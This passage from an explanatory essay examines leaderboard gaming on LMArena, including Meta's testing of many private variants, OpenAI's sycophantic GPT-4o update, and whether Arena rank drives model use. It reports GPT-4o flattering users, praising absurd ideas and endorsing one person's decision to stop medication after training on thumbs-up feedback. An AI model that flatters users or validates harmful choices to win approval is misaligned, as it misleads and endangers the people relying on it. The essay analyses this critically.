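LMArena also promised that a future policy would state that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy could have been clearer. Even if everyone is allowed to do this, the policy can still favour companies that know about it and have as many as 27 variants to test.

The two sides also disagree about publishing results. Singh and colleagues want every score published, including those of private variants, and want developers limited to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models, which protects companies' unreleased work but also lets them keep their failures private. Instead of setting a limit, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score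 "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. The ranking that IT之家 reported in September 2026 labelled one new Google model's score preliminary, but that may only mean the model had few votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that its researchers had a stake in its complaints, because Cohere competes on Arena. Willison called the paper "quite salty" for this reason, but also thought that choosing the best of dozens of variants was a classic way to game a leaderboard. The paper's abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference also gives the count of 27 variants, but refers to "one provider" without naming Meta.

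### GPT-4o's flattery

In the same month as the Maverick dispute, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports that it praised absurd business ideas and supported one person's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

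Critics of leaderboards sometimes cite this to show what happens when a company pursues votes. The comparison makes sense, but the published accounts describe a different kind of feedback from votes.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

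OpenAI didn't catch this in its checks before the release. The update did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

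*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the version called "HH" won its test because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned against releasing it. The detail about returning users fits with OpenAI's statement that its user tests look at usage as well as ratings, although OpenAI's own account emphasises usage less.

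In a December 2025 memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), he told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) quotes another line from the memo: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena." Schechner, Jin and Hagey also report that an earlier shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o so flattering. The shift had also greatly increased the number of daily users, which a person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

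The memo is good evidence that OpenAI's leadership wanted a high rank in December 2025, but it can't show why the company changed GPT-4o eight months earlier. It also doesn't show that OpenAI used the thumbs-up signal to win Arena votes, since the company had an obvious reason to want ChatGPT's own users to be happy. The claim that chasing Arena caused the flattery is an inference that none of these accounts directly supports.

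The episode is still relevant because people usually give a thumbs-up, like an Arena vote, before they know whether the answer helped. It shows that training on such approval can change a model's behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss. Developers that reject leaderboards in favour of data from their own products, as Zuckerberg said Meta had done, face the same risk.

OpenAI kept using user feedback, but promised to test for flattery, give more weight to expert testers' views, and block a release over problems such as hallucination or personality even when user tests look good. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general descriptions of these changes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. By December, according to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of user feedback and could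 now benefit from it.

### What Meta gained and lost

Meta immediately gained a second-place ranking to advertise on the day it launched Llama 4. It also learned which of its variants voters liked and could collect many real requests. The tuning can't have been very expensive, since Zuckerberg later called it relatively easy.

But the launch became known for a misleading score. Arena rebuked the company in public, and the released model's 32nd place probably looked worse because another version had placed second. Most of the damage came from the mismatch between the two versions, so a company that tunes the model it sells would avoid much of it.

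It is hard to say whether Meta lost customers over this. Any damage to its reputation didn't stop its later models from doing well with Arena's voters, who choose before they see the models' names. In the IT之家 ranking for the week to November 15, 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder was third with 1511 points, and it fell to fourth the following week when a new Google model overtook it.

### Does a higher rank bring more use?

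If a high leaderboard rank brought in customers, a developer might have a good reason to tune for it even when users gained nothing. The best public data on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models and counts the tokens each one processes.

*Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated statistical analysis by The Stochastic Parrot, compared 26 models' use on OpenRouter in October 2026 with their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which isn't a preference ranking. It found no clear relationship. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest but ranked fifth in use, and GPT-6 Astra scored second but ranked 20th. The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, processed twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5, although its score was below the median.

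This is weak evidence about Arena, partly because it tests a different ranking. The sample also leaves out any model that never reached OpenRouter's daily top 50, so it can't show whether low scores keep models out of that group. With 26 models, the estimate is very imprecise. The data are consistent with a model that scores ten points higher having half as much use or one and a half times as much.

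Price is one reason a model's rank and its use might diverge. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena with 1507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505, according to IT之家. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6. Under Arena's formula, a two-point lead means voters would choose Fable 5 about 50.3% of the time, so a customer who makes millions of requests has little reason to pay double for it.

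A better test would follow the same models over time and check whether use rises after a model gains rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) provides suitable data, with Arena rankings for 422 models from 59 organisations and OpenRouter's daily traffic for 408 models over 620 days. But a new model often gains rank and users at the same time because it is better. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the rank from the effect of the improvement, perhaps by comparing models that narrowly reached a prominent position, such as first place, with models that narrowly missed it. In addition, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who may pay less attention to a chat ranking than the public does.

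Events at OpenAI since the memo suggest that chat rankings matter less in some markets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in programming and among business customers. Those customers can test a model on their own work. But much else changed in those months, and OpenAI might have done worse without its effort to improve ChatGPT.

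### Claude's first places in 2026

Anthropic's results on Arena seem to be a good argument for not tuning. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. In the first week of September 2026, Claude models held the top three places. Two months later, Google's Gemini 4 models had taken the top two, but five of the top eight models were still Claude. If Anthropic achieved this without trying to please voters, a lab can decline to tune and still rank highly.

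There is no clear public evidence of whether Anthropic tunes its models for Arena. A first place would not show whether Claude rose because the models got better, because Anthropic began to give more attention to what voters like, or because Arena changed how it calculates the ranking, for example through style control.

One result suggests that Anthropic doesn't choose its releases by their Arena scores. In mid-November 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1482 points, about 20 points behind the older Opus 4.6. A company that chose each new version for its appeal to voters would be unlikely to release one that voters liked less than its predecessor. But one model is weak evidence, and Anthropic could still be using preference data in training for other reasons.

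Claude's scores also changed surprisingly little from one version to the next. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.6 all scored between 1504 and 1507 in September. Fable 5.2 joined the ranking in November with 1503, the same score Opus 4.6 had by then. Either the new models were hardly better at what Arena's visitors ask for, or the visitors couldn't see the improvement. In both cases, a developer would learn little about its progress from these scores.

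A lab that doesn't tune for votes may score lower on Arena, but it is easier to put an upper limit on that loss than to measure it. In the week to November 15, Gemini 4 Carbon led the best Claude model by 19 points, so voters would choose it over Claude about 53% of the time. If Anthropic doesn't tune for votes and Google does, tuning might account for anywhere from none to all of that gap. Only Anthropic could find out, by tuning a copy of Claude for Arena and testing it against the ordinary version. Few users would notice a difference that small in everyday use, but it was enough to put Claude fourth in the ranking.
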